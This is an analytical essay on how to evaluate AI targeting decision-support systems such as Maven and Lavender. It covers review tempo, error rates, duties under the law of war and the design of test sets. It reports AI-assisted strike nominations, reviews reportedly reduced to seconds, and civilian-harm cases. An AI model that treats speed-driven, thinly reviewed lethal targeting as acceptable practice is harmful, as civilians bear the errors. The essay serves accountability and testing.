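# Evaluating AI Decision-Support Systems for Military Targeting in Operational Use

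## What targeting decision-support systems do and how fast they are used

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to give information or recommendations to people making a decision. Armed forces use such software for logistics, planning and targeting, the work of choosing what to attack and how. In targeting, the software typically produces nominations, which are proposals that a commander consider a particular person or object as a target. An officer can reject a nomination, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

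The literature has no settled definition of a decision-support system, so *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions instead. Such a system takes in many kinds of data, generates information suited to each user's job, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that follow a decision, shares a common picture among units, and passes data directly to other military systems. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts the systems by whether their output describes (a map of detected vehicles), predicts (a score for how likely a person is to belong to an armed group) or prescribes (a ranked list of aircraft for a strike). It also cautions that, despite the word "support", these systems can weaken the judgement they are meant to help.

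### One nomination, from sensor to damage report

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for targeting. The data company Palantir built it from Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video for objects. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for it.

Suppose a vehicle that may be a mobile missile launcher stops at the edge of a town. Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted communications each provide some evidence of it, and Maven gathers their output. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024 at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. An image-recognition model scans the pictures and marks the vehicle with a yellow box on an analyst's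 screen. Blue boxes mark places that forces must not strike. The software does all of this before the analyst confirms or corrects the label.

Once a vehicle's label is confirmed, staff still have to fix its location, compare it with other intelligence, decide whether it is a lawful target and rank it against the other targets on the list before anyone may attack it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, lists the steps in order: find, identify, locate, filter down to the lawful and valid targets, prioritise, assign to a firing unit, fire. Software helps throughout by putting the sources on one map and passing the file from desk to desk, but people judge whether a target is lawful.

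The software does more at the weapon stage. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or units that could carry out the strike, using criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel, and an officer picks one. Maven routes the request up the chain of command, where a commander approves or refuses it. On approval, the system automatically sends the target data and fire orders to artillery units, which then fire. Drones and satellites film the result, and analysts assess the damage. Software can also help with this assessment and start the next round of nominations. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the current system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

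The targeting workflow is the path from data through model, interface, reviewers, legal advice and command decision to strike and assessment. A reviewer is anyone who checks a nomination before a commander approves the attack.

How long targeting takes depends on the weapon. Artillery can act on a fire order almost at once. Planned US air strikes follow a 72-hour cycle, and developing and nominating targets takes about 24 of those hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that much of this work is still done in spreadsheets and slides. So when an officer spends 45 seconds reviewing a nomination, that review may be one of several checks or the only real one, and we can't tell which from the speed alone.

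### Image recognition, data fusion and language models

Maven contains at least three kinds of software, which fail in different ways, although people tend to speak of it as a single AI.

Image recognition labels objects in pictures. It typically fails by missing a launcher under netting or labelling a fuel truck as a launcher. The name "Maven" causes some confusion because it is used for two systems. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, has an imagery-analysis tool called NGA Maven, which Breaking Defense (2025) treats as separate from the Maven Smart System. Testing NGA Maven's image models does not test the platform that displays their detections.

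Data fusion joins records from different sources that concern the same place or thing. This is much of Maven's appeal to its users. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff had previously moved detections by hand among eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time just collecting data. Fusion can fail even when every image model works perfectly, for instance by attaching an outdated record to a correctly located building. Central Command's preliminary assessment of the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, cites out-of-date US intelligence maps.

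Language models are the general-purpose text systems behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT. Inside Maven they let officers ask questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the programme, says that in Iran the language models sped up the processes around a decision but did not find targets through computer vision. *Testing the Limits*, an August 2026 essay by Shoker, a former OpenAI policy lead, and Dorsey, a scholar of international law, states that US forces used them there to identify and prioritise targets. These accounts are probably compatible, because a model that ranks targets can determine which nominations people look at first without processing an image. Klare describes commanders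 asking for lists by category, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and getting them back ranked by strategic importance.

This part of the platform is also the least stable. Claude, developed by Anthropic, supplied Maven's language functions until 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over limits on military use and the Pentagon told its vendors to remove the model. CSIS could not say which company's model would replace it. Any test of Maven run with Claude would have to be repeated with the new model.

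### Errors and tests

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, sets the standard that a nomination has to meet. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions, and refrain from attacks that would cause disproportionate civilian harm.

A system can fail that standard in two ways. It can nominate a person or object that is not a lawful target (a false nomination), or fail to nominate a lawful target that was present in the data (a missed target). To count either kind of error, evaluators need ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each test case, established independently of the system under test. If the system's own score influences the answers they record as correct, they measure only how well the system agrees with itself.

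Ground truth is easy to establish for some questions and nearly unobtainable for others. Evaluators can easily confirm that a picture shows a tank if they parked the tank there. It is harder to determine whether a vehicle is a lawful target, since a model may label a truck correctly and still produce a false nomination because the truck belongs to a farmer. Even after a man is dead, evaluators may not know whether he belonged to an armed group.

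A static benchmark tests the software on a fixed set of cases with known answers, without operators or operational conditions. It is quick to run, and anyone can repeat it on the next version. A full-workflow evaluation tests the model, data, interface, people and procedures together under realistic conditions.

With the same benchmark score, a model can send many more false nominations to the commander when reviewers have less time. Suppose it produces 1,000 nominations, of which 50 are false. Unhurried reviewers catch 45 of the false ones, and 5 reach the commander. With a fraction of the time, the same reviewers catch 10, and 40 reach the commander.

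### How fast people use them

The best-known figure for an individual's pace comes from Manson's Bloomberg feature *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (February 2024). One US targeting officer said he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. If he spent the full hour on sign-offs, the average time for each fell from 120 seconds to 45. These figures rest on his own account, which outsiders can't check against a log, and they don't measure how many of the sign-offs were correct.

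Figures for the 2026 war against Iran are official counts on a much larger scale. The campaign began on 28 February, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. CSIS describes this as about ten times what was possible before the system existed. Klare reports a White House tally of 8 April that put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Manson recalled a figure of roughly 6,000 for the first ten days. If she is right, the daily average fell from about 600 in that period to about 250 afterwards.

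These totals do not show how long a person spent reviewing each target. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds for the entire force, but with many teams working in parallel, each reviewer could have had far longer, and some targets were presumably on file before the war. The totals also leave out the nominations that reviewers rejected, and without that number outsiders cannot tell whether review was filtering anything.

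Capacity claims describe how many targets a system could process, not how many were attacked. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson, reports a capacity of about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 after. The source for the fivefold gain is an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Probasco reports a still higher goal among Army leaders, who wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they chose and the ones they dismissed. In its Scarlet Dragon exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps had already used about 20 people to match the output of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. If all 20 worked alone and did nothing but make decisions, a rate of 1,000 an hour would leave 72 seconds per decision.

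All of these numbers measure staff and time. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the evidence it presents is about productivity. The conclusion may be true, but supporting it would require a count of errors before and after Maven was introduced.

### Lavender and the 20-second claim

The most disputed figures come from Israel's systems in Gaza. *Stop Saying "AI"*, a 2026 paper, reports that the Gospel evaluates objects such as buildings and tunnels, while Lavender ranks people. Lavender scores each person on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The score can rise if someone shares a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently changes address or phone number, or appears in Hamas files.

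A score like this is harder to check than the label on an object in a yellow box. A reviewer can look at a picture of a launcher and disagree with the label, but a photograph doesn't show whether someone belongs to an organisation, so checking the score properly requires separate intelligence about the person.

The first long account of Lavender appeared on 3 April 2024 in the sister publications +972 and Local Call (Fortune, 2024). Shoker and Dorsey repeat the two numbers that have circulated most widely since: a list of 37,000 people and the 20 seconds that some soldiers spent validating a target. Both come from press reporting, not published military records. The 37,000 figure does not show how many of the people listed were reviewed or attacked.

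A later Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), describes longer review times than early reports did. According to the text republished by the NZ Herald, about 300 soldiers staffed the target operation around the clock early in the war, and vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the investigation when it calls the early reports that reviewers had only seconds "likely incorrect".

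That goes further than the Post's evidence does. The investigation never mentions the 20-second figure. Three minutes is nine times as long, which is evidence against any claim that every Lavender nomination got 20 seconds. But the same article also describes checks being reduced to almost nothing. At the start of the war, the army cut the human-derived intelligence required to validate a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Another source said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. That check could easily be done in 20 seconds. Practice seems to have varied by unit and by week, and no public record shows how common each practice was.

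The Israel Defense Forces told the Post that it was "off the mark" to claim that its use of AI endangers lives, and that the tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. Israel has also played down the technology, likening it to a glorified Excel sheet. But in November 2023 the military announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, and a former chief of staff boasted that output had gone from 50 new targets a year to 100 a day.

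US commanders also say that a person always makes the final decision. Even if that is true in every case, it doesn't establish how good the decision is, since a person can approve a target after five hours of work or none. Former officials told the Post that senior Israeli commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, so they could not check the algorithm's output more closely.

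### The thing to evaluate

Shoker and Dorsey conclude from cases like these that evaluators of military targeting systems should examine the model together with its data and interfaces, the people who operate it, the command structure, and the speed at which outputs become decisions, rather than test the model alone. A model that performs acceptably on a static benchmark may behave very differently when people must process thousands of its outputs and have only seconds to exercise judgement. They also argue that states bear the burden of proving, before deployment, that a system works within the law.

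Shoker and Dorsey base their argument on how these systems operate and on what developers' tests leave out. They report no experiment that measures the gap between a benchmark score and the performance of a working targeting cell, so the size of that gap is an open question. Component tests are still useful under their position, because when a full trial goes badly, evaluators need to find out whether the image model, an old map or a hurried reviewer caused the failure.

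Standard software testing is more likely to omit tempo than any other item on their list. On this view, a trial in which officers spend 120 seconds on each Maven nomination would not justify using the same software with the same officers at 45 seconds per nomination.

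## What the law of war requires a test to show

International humanitarian law imposes duties on attackers but almost never sets a measurable threshold for meeting them. To test a targeting workflow against the law, evaluators have to turn each duty into a claim that a trial could disprove, such as "Reviewers who have 45 seconds and the usual intelligence file catch at least 80 percent of false nominations." "Reviewers verify every target" is too vague to test, because even a glance at the screen could count as verification. No treaty specifies the 80 percent figure, so the force has to choose it, write it down before the trial and defend it afterwards.

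### Which rules bind which states

Most of the duties come from *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. According to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Maven and Lavender, the two best-documented targeting systems, therefore belong to states outside the treaty, the United States and Israel respectively.

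Customary law, the rules that states follow in practice because they accept them as law, binds those states anyway. *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts, 2005) summarises an ICRC project to work out these rules from what states do, and lists them by number. Rules 1 to 24 repeat most of the Protocol's duties on targeting. Nearly all of them apply both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups, and they bind the armed groups too.

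Customary law is less clear than the treaty about people whose status is in doubt, and this matters for testing. Article 50 of the Protocol counts them as civilians, but Henckaerts lists the treatment of doubtful cases among the questions that state practice leaves unclear. It is also unclear whether members of armed groups are civilians who lose protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, or whether their membership leaves them open to attack at any time.

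This second uncertainty affects the ground truth for a system like Lavender. Suppose it gives a high score to a fighter who is asleep at home. The nomination is correct if membership is enough, and arguably false if only current participation counts. No test can settle which reading is right, so evaluators should at least record the one they used, and could count the errors under both.

### Turning duties into claims

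The table pairs each duty with its legal source and a claim that evaluators could refute. Where the word "stated" appears, the force has to supply the figure.

| Duty | Protocol article; customary rule | Claim that a test could refute |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction: attack only combatants and military objectives | 48, 51, 52; Rules 1 and 7 | At operational speed, no more than a stated share of approved nominations are false |
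| Presumption of civilian status in doubt | 50(1), 52(3); custom unclear for persons | When a file lacks the decisive evidence, the workflow holds it back in at least a stated share of cases |
| Constant care to spare civilians | 57(1); Rule 15 | When the data or the model gets worse, staff notice and respond within a stated time |
| Doing everything feasible to verify | 57(2)(a)(i); Rule 16 | Reviewers with the time and data available in operations detect a stated share of false nominations |
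| Choosing weapons and targets that endanger civilians least | 57(2)(a)(ii), 57(3); Rules 17 and 21 | Between options of similar military value, the workflow picks the less dangerous one in at least a stated share of cases |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii); Rules 14 and 18 | A stated share of the known facts about civilians nearby reach the commander before the decision |
| Cancelling or suspending an attack | 57(2)(b); Rule 19 | News that a target is protected stops the strike if it arrives at least a stated time before firing |

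The principle of distinction applies to the status of a person or object at the time of attack. Article 52 ties an object's status to "the circumstances ruling at the time", and under Article 51 civilians lose protection only "for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. A truck that carried rockets on Monday may be carrying vegetables on Thursday. Every correct answer in a test set therefore needs a date and time, because otherwise a system can score well using outdated information.

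The presumption in doubt covers people and objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. If a system estimates a 90 percent chance that a man is a fighter, there remains a 10 percent chance that he is a civilian, which a strict reader could call doubt. Forces clearly attack on less than certainty, so they have some threshold, and evaluators should get it in writing. Evaluators can then take files on real targets, remove the evidence that settles the matter and give them to the system. It should withhold the nomination, even though the man in the file really is a fighter.

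Whether a verification claim holds can depend on the setting. In the previous section's example, unhurried reviewers caught 90 percent of the false nominations and hurried reviewers caught 20 percent. A force that had claimed that its reviewers catch 80 percent would meet that claim only in the unhurried trial, even though both trials used the same software and the same people.

Some claims can be rejected without running a trial. One soldier reportedly checked only that the targets Lavender nominated were male. If 90 of every 100 people wrongly nominated are men, a reviewer who checks only sex, and never makes a mistake, would catch only 10 of those 100.

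The duty to choose the option least dangerous to civilians is relevant to software that ranks options. If Maven's criteria for ranking aircraft don't include expected harm to civilians, the officer has to account for it separately, and a hurried officer may just choose the top-ranked option. Evaluators can test whether the ranking reflects this harm by using pairs of options that differ only in the danger to people nearby.

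Testing whether an attack can be cancelled is mostly a matter of timing. In successive runs of an exercise, evaluators can send a message, for instance that a bus has stopped beside the target, ten minutes before firing, then five, then one. The latest message that still stops the strike marks the end of the real window for cancelling. That window may be very short where the platform automatically sends fire orders to artillery on approval. The treaty is worded a little more strictly than customary law. Article 57 requires that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended", while Rule 19 requires everything feasible to cancel or suspend it.

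Constant care is the vaguest duty, and a single trial can test only part of it. It applies to military operations in general, including staff work done long before anyone plans a particular attack. One fair test is to degrade a data feed halfway through an exercise without telling anyone and see who notices.

### Three stages at which verification can fail

Verifying a target requires checking several claims, because a nomination can go wrong at several points. Wolf (2025), a legal scholar, distinguishes three in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*. Legal qualification determines which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets. Classification determines whether a particular person or object belongs to one of those kinds. Identification and location establish whether the man in a certain house is the man the staff classified. Wolf illustrates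 these stages with press reports on Lavender and on a second Israeli system, Where's Daddy?, which reportedly alerted operators when a listed person reached home. Wolf does not assume that the reports are accurate.

Soldiers who meet an enemy face to face usually need only one of the last two stages, since they see the uniform and the location together. A system like Lavender classifies people from records, possibly before anyone knows where they are, and someone has to find them later. Errors in the two stages compound. If 90 percent of classifications and 90 percent of locations are right, and the errors are independent, staff get both right in only 81 percent of cases.

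Legal writers mostly discuss verification as a matter of qualification, such as whether a bridge serves a military purpose. But verification can also fail at identification, as when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a different building. A report to the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal described a commander's duty both to collect intelligence on targets and to identify them properly. Wolf argues persuasively that the duty must cover every stage, because otherwise a force could lawfully undo careful legal work by being careless about which building it hit.

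For legal qualification, the claim is that the force may lawfully attack everyone who fits the written description of a target class. Wolf finds little sign that states use AI for this step, so the test concerns the description and the lawyers who approved it. Evaluators can write short case files about people who fit the description and ask lawyers from outside the unit whether each person may be attacked. If the class is "operatives of armed group X", a medic who only treats the group's wounded may fit it, and so does a fighter too badly injured to defend himself. The law protects both. If nothing later in the workflow screens them out, the claim has failed before any software is used.

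For classification, the claim is that no more than a stated share of nominations are false at the threshold the unit uses. Sometimes a system can directly detect the fact that makes someone a target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. More often it relies on proxies, which are signs that tend to accompany that fact. A uniform is a good proxy in a war between regular armies, while changing phones every few months is a weak one. Lavender reportedly combined several weak proxies into a score. In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows all ten of a system's signs has a 90 percent probability of being a target. For a person who shows nine, the probability drops to 80 or 75 percent, depending on which sign is missing.

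A stricter threshold reduces false nominations but misses more targets. Suppose that 99 percent of people who show every sign are targets, but only half of all targets show every sign. A force that requires every sign will make one false nomination in a hundred and miss half the targets. If it relaxes the requirement, it will find more targets but also nominate more civilians. A classification claim therefore has to state the threshold, because otherwise the force could pass the test at one setting and fight at another.

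The claim also needs a stated denominator. Wolf uses "rate of false positives" for both the share of civilians whom the system wrongly nominates and the share of nominations that are wrong. A rate of 1 percent means 20,000 false nominations under the first definition if the system screens two million civilians, but only 370 under the second if it produces a list of 37,000 names. Reviewers and commanders see only nominations, so the second quantity describes what they have to verify.

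A test result also holds only for populations like the one tested. Wolf gives the example of a system trained on data in which most targets came from one ethnic group and most civilians from another. The system may treat ethnicity as a sign that someone is a target. If it is then used where the civilians also belong to the first group, it may nominate many more of them.

The claim to test for identification and location is that the person or object at the aim point is the one that staff classified, in at least a stated share of cases. A force can test this on its own people by giving volunteers phones, letting them lend the phones, swap them or leave them at home as families do, and counting how often the system places someone at an address where he isn't. For buildings, evaluators compare the recorded location and use with a new survey to catch out-of-date maps like those cited in Central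 Command's preliminary assessment of the Minab school strike.

Wolf also argues that the first precaution available to a force that relies on proxies is to measure how often they are wrong. On that reasoning, Article 57 requires the measurement where it is feasible, and a force that skipped it would have breached the duty even if the system later turned out to be excellent. This is a scholar's argument and not a settled rule, but it follows closely from the text. If the error rate is very high and reviewers fail to correct the errors, the attacks may also be indiscriminate, which Article 51 prohibits outright.

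### Can a force plead lack of time?

Article 57 requires only feasible checks, and Quéguiner's article on precautions in attack treats feasibility as the limit on the attacker's duties. Wolf reports that feasible is usually defined as "practicable or practically possible", taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf concludes that a precaution is feasible when the harm it prevents outweighs its military disadvantages, which may be delay, extra staff or escaped targets. Most rules of war don't allow this weighing. For example, a force can't excuse a deliberate attack on civilians by arguing that restraint would have put it at a military disadvantage.

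Feasibility therefore depends on error rates. A precaution that halves the share of false nominations removes 100 of them from every 1,000 nominations if two in ten are false, but only five if one in a hundred is false. The precaution could be compulsory in the first case and optional in the second, even if it is equally burdensome in both. A force that has never measured its error rate can't make this calculation, so it has a weak basis for calling any precaution infeasible.

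Wolf accepts that longer review has a military drawback, because the same number of reviewers then get through fewer targets. The Protocol has no special rule for urgency that a commander creates, so whether a force may use a pace it set itself as a justification is open to interpretation.

Sometimes the enemy's actions limit the time for review. A launcher that is about to fire will be gone in minutes, and a slow review may get people on the reviewer's own side killed. In a planned campaign against fixed sites, if headquarters orders 1,000 strikes in a day, the time for each review depends on that order and on how many reviewers are on shift. One officer can sign off on 80 Maven targets an hour only by spending 45 seconds on each. At the older pace of two minutes each, 80 an hour takes three officers, so a lack of review time in such a campaign is a result of assigning too few reviewers.

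The text supports holding the force to its choice. The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which can include whoever fixed the daily total. Constant care applies to operations as a whole, so it covers decisions about tempo. If time runs out while a person's status is still in doubt, he counts as a civilian under Article 50. Infeasibility can excuse a missing check, but the force still lacks the evidence that the check might have provided. Wolf similarly argues that an attack without the precaution must still meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality. The argument from doubt is weaker against states outside the Protocol, because customary law on this point is unclear.

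Speed can have a military value that doesn't appear when targets are assessed one at a time. Destroying an air defence network in one night may shorten a war, for example. Commanders may count that benefit, but they have to weigh it against any increase in errors. A force that chose its tempo should therefore be able to produce its error rates at both speeds and an estimate of the military advantage it would have lost at the slower one. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, list speed among the factors that can distort human oversight of these systems, which is a reason to distrust an error rate measured without time pressure.

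### Where measurement stops

An attack breaks the proportionality rule if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and Henckaerts found that state practice adds nothing to the treaty on how to weigh one against the other. A proportionality judgment therefore has no ground truth, and a benchmark that scored it would measure agreement with whoever wrote the answers. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) stresses that the law requires context-specific assessments. That paper concerns autonomous weapons, but the same law applies to a commander considering a decision-support system's recommendation.

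Evaluators can test much of what goes into a proportionality judgment. Customary Rule 18 requires each side to do everything feasible to assess whether the harm would be excessive, so collecting the information is itself a duty. Evaluators can plant facts in the data, such as a clinic next door or a school that lets out at three, and check whether the commander has them when the decision is due. They can also compare forecasts of civilian deaths with outcomes, without having to judge the military gains. If staff expected two civilian deaths from each of 100 strikes and investigators later find 500 deaths, the forecasts were far too low.

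*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) warns against letting such figures replace legal and ethical judgement. It describes decision-support software as the next step in a longer trend of turning these judgements into numeric thresholds and statistical models, with added speed and scale. Commanders may then make decisions that an algorithm seems to justify but the law forbids.

One of Dorsey's examples is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a US strike needed approval from a more senior officer. The Pentagon had dropped it from doctrine by 2018. The value was meant to determine who approved a strike, not whether the strike was lawful, but officers may come to treat any strike below it as permitted. A first estimate can also bias later judgements, even after better information has arrived. Counting only expected deaths also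 leaves out injuries to civilians and damage to civilian property, which the Protocol includes.

Defenders of structured estimates can reply that a commander without one still guesses. Nobody can check the guess afterwards, and it may change with fatigue or with the last strike he saw. If an estimate is written down, staff can find the error in it and correct the method. Dorsey grants that these tools can sometimes help prevent violations. Critics of quantification also want forces to compare expected harm with the harm they caused, which requires a record of what they expected. Some lawyers go further and argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it.

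The reply is convincing about facts, since a good model may well beat intuition at estimating how many people sleep in a building. It is much less convincing about whether their deaths would be excessive, and the concern is that commanders who get a confident answer to the first question will neglect the second. Because this concern is about how commanders behave, evaluators can test it without scoring anyone's verdict. They give two matched groups of officers the same proposed strike, with an initial estimate of 2 civilian deaths for one group and 20 for the other. Both groups then receive the same corrected estimate of 8. If approval rates differ by more than chance would explain, the initial estimate has influenced the decision. The same design can test whether the order in which options appear on the screen affects decisions.

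### Is targeting software a "means or method of warfare"?

Article 36 applies earlier than the duties discussed so far, which concern the conduct of operations and attacks. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that this is one of the few rules of humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war. The article requires a party to the Protocol to examine the legality of targeting software itself before anyone uses it, but only if the software counts as a new weapon, means or method of warfare.

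The Protocol defines none of the three terms. A 2022 post on the ICRC's blog argues for a wide reading, in which states should review "technologies of warfare" in general, because unarmed technologies may influence what a military can do just as much as its weapons. Dorsey and Bo supply a factual premise for this view. They argue from a case study of reported Israeli practice that decision-support systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, although they are often described as mere aids. "Method" fits these systems better than "weapon", because choosing whom to attack by combining weak signs from people's phone records is a way of waging war. Wolf calls this a method of warfare in passing, though in writing about precautions rather than Article 36.

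The narrow reading also has some support in the text. Article 36 is headed "New weapons", and Article 35 deals partly with weapons, projectiles and material. A decision-support system injures nobody until a person acts on its output, and Article 57 already governs that person. A broader reading could also extend review to maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets, since they inform attacks too. Israel's comparison of its tools to a glorified Excel sheet fits the narrow reading, whether or not Israel intended it to. States could keep the scope of review manageable by covering only software that names or ranks particular targets, which would exclude tools such as weather forecasts.

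The dispute has limited legal effect for the United States and Israel, the states with the best-documented systems. Neither is a party to the Protocol, and the customary rules that Henckaerts lists restrict particular weapons without imposing a duty to review new ones. Going by that list, any review they carry out rests on their own law or policy. In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding political declaration on military AI, which dozens of states have since endorsed. It calls for steps "such as legal reviews" to keep the use of military AI in general lawful, but it does not settle whether Article 36 requires such reviews for decision support.

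A reviewing lawyer would need much the same evidence as a commander, because the lawyer must judge the software against the same Articles 48 to 57. The main practical difference concerns updates, because Article 36 applies to what is new and the Protocol doesn't define when a revised system becomes a new one. Maven kept its name after the Pentagon's order to remove Claude, but it needed a different language model. On the wide reading, a party to the Protocol that made such a change would have a strong reason to review the system again.

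## Testing the model on its own

When a force swaps the language model inside a platform such as Maven, evaluators should first repeat the test of the model alone, without operators. A bad result can be enough to reject the model, because reviewers can't recover a launcher that the model never showed them. A good result is less conclusive, because it measures only how often the model is right on cases like those in the test, at one setting of the software, and not how many of its mistakes reviewers would remove.

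### Labels and legal status

An image benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a truck, but not whether that truck is a lawful target at that moment. Suppose a test set contains pictures of 1,000 trucks in a war zone, and an armed group is using 200 of them. If the model labels 950 as trucks, its benchmark score is 95 percent. If the platform nominated every truck the model recognised, and the model recognised the group's trucks and the others equally well, 190 of the 950 nominations would be correct. Precision, the share of nominations that are correct, would be 20 percent. Raising it would require information from outside the image model, such as intercepted communications or a record of where the truck has been.

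Labels can also mislead when the object is unmistakably military. Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine Maven's algorithms could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. A benchmark whose only label is "tank" counts both as correct. But a wreck is arguably no longer a military objective, since hitting it again brings no definite military advantage. People may also have gathered around it.

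*Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026), a paper on defences against drones, argues that distinction is a valid legal question but need not be a direct requirement on a machine-learning model that has no context. On this view, requiring the model to prove that it can tell military from civilian objects may hinder innovation. The argument is sound for most image models, because training can't recover a fact that the picture doesn't contain. But another part of the workflow must then meet the requirement by supplying the missing context, and if nobody names that part, nobody will test it.

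Evaluators can separately record what the object is and whether it was a lawful target at the recorded time for every test case. The second answer can be "impossible to tell from the model's input." If that is the answer in 70 percent of cases, the image model can't settle the legal question in those cases, however well it scores. A system like Lavender outputs a claim about status directly, with no intermediate label to score, so evaluators can score it only on the second, harder question.

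### Maven outside the desert

Maven's history is the best public evidence of how far a model's performance can fall in a new setting. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that special operators in Somalia disconnected the first version in 2017 because they found it useless. With a contractor's help, they later got some value from it, although more than half of its detections were wrong. The models improved in the dry landscapes that supplied most of their training data. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, gives a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan.

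When the Maven programme tried its algorithms in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was green, accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. In Ukraine, snow and unfamiliar Russian equipment lowered detection scores to between 10 and 30 percent. Scores began to recover after the Maven team gathered new satellite images and had its vendors retrain the algorithms, but Manson stresses that this took time. A force that wants to use AI in the opening days of a war needs models that already fit the terrain and the enemy's equipment.

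The most quoted accuracy figures come from Manson's February 2024 Bloomberg feature. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of it by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, and that Maven did worse outside deserts. These figures are outdated because they describe software that is nearly three years old or older, and vendors have since retrained and replaced models.

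Nobody appears to have published a newer overall figure. Officials have mostly talked about speed. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, one official says the best measure of a year's progress is how quickly the models run, and that latency had improved by 80 percent in a year. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has written formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them from its Maven programme. The scores a model needs to pass do not seem to be public. Manson gives the most recent account of accuracy, which concerns ships. After a collection effort that began in 2023, an algorithm could pick out a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But she says accuracy is well short of what anyone would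 want, and that on a vessel with a single camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking.

The comparison with analysts is also weaker than it looks. Manson told The Wire China that the programme struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline, so the 84 percent is best read as one unit's result, not a general human rate. People and models may also miss different things. Kraus describes a raid in which an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. If 60 and 84 percent were the shares of objects found, and the misses were independent, people and the model together would find about 94 percent. A test should therefore record which objects each found, as well as how many.

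### Building the test set

The test data should come from the intended theatre, even if the training data already covers it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that developers train on many landscapes but validate only in temperate Europe. Each round of tuning improves the model's European score, but it gradually gets worse in places it once handled well, and nobody notices because nobody tests there. The same happens on a smaller scale whenever developers see the test set, so evaluators should keep one that developers never see.

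Evaluators should split the training and test data by place and date. A drone that circles a truck for ten minutes produces thousands of nearly identical frames. If some of those frames go into training and the rest into the test, the model scores well by recognising that one truck.

Answer keys need checking too. According to Manson, Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services to label images, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Labelling is still a problem, although the geospatial agency now has a $700 million contract for it. If 10 percent of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores 90 percent, and a model that has learned the labellers' habitual mistakes can score higher. Two people should label each case independently, and evaluators should check the labels against physical evidence where possible.

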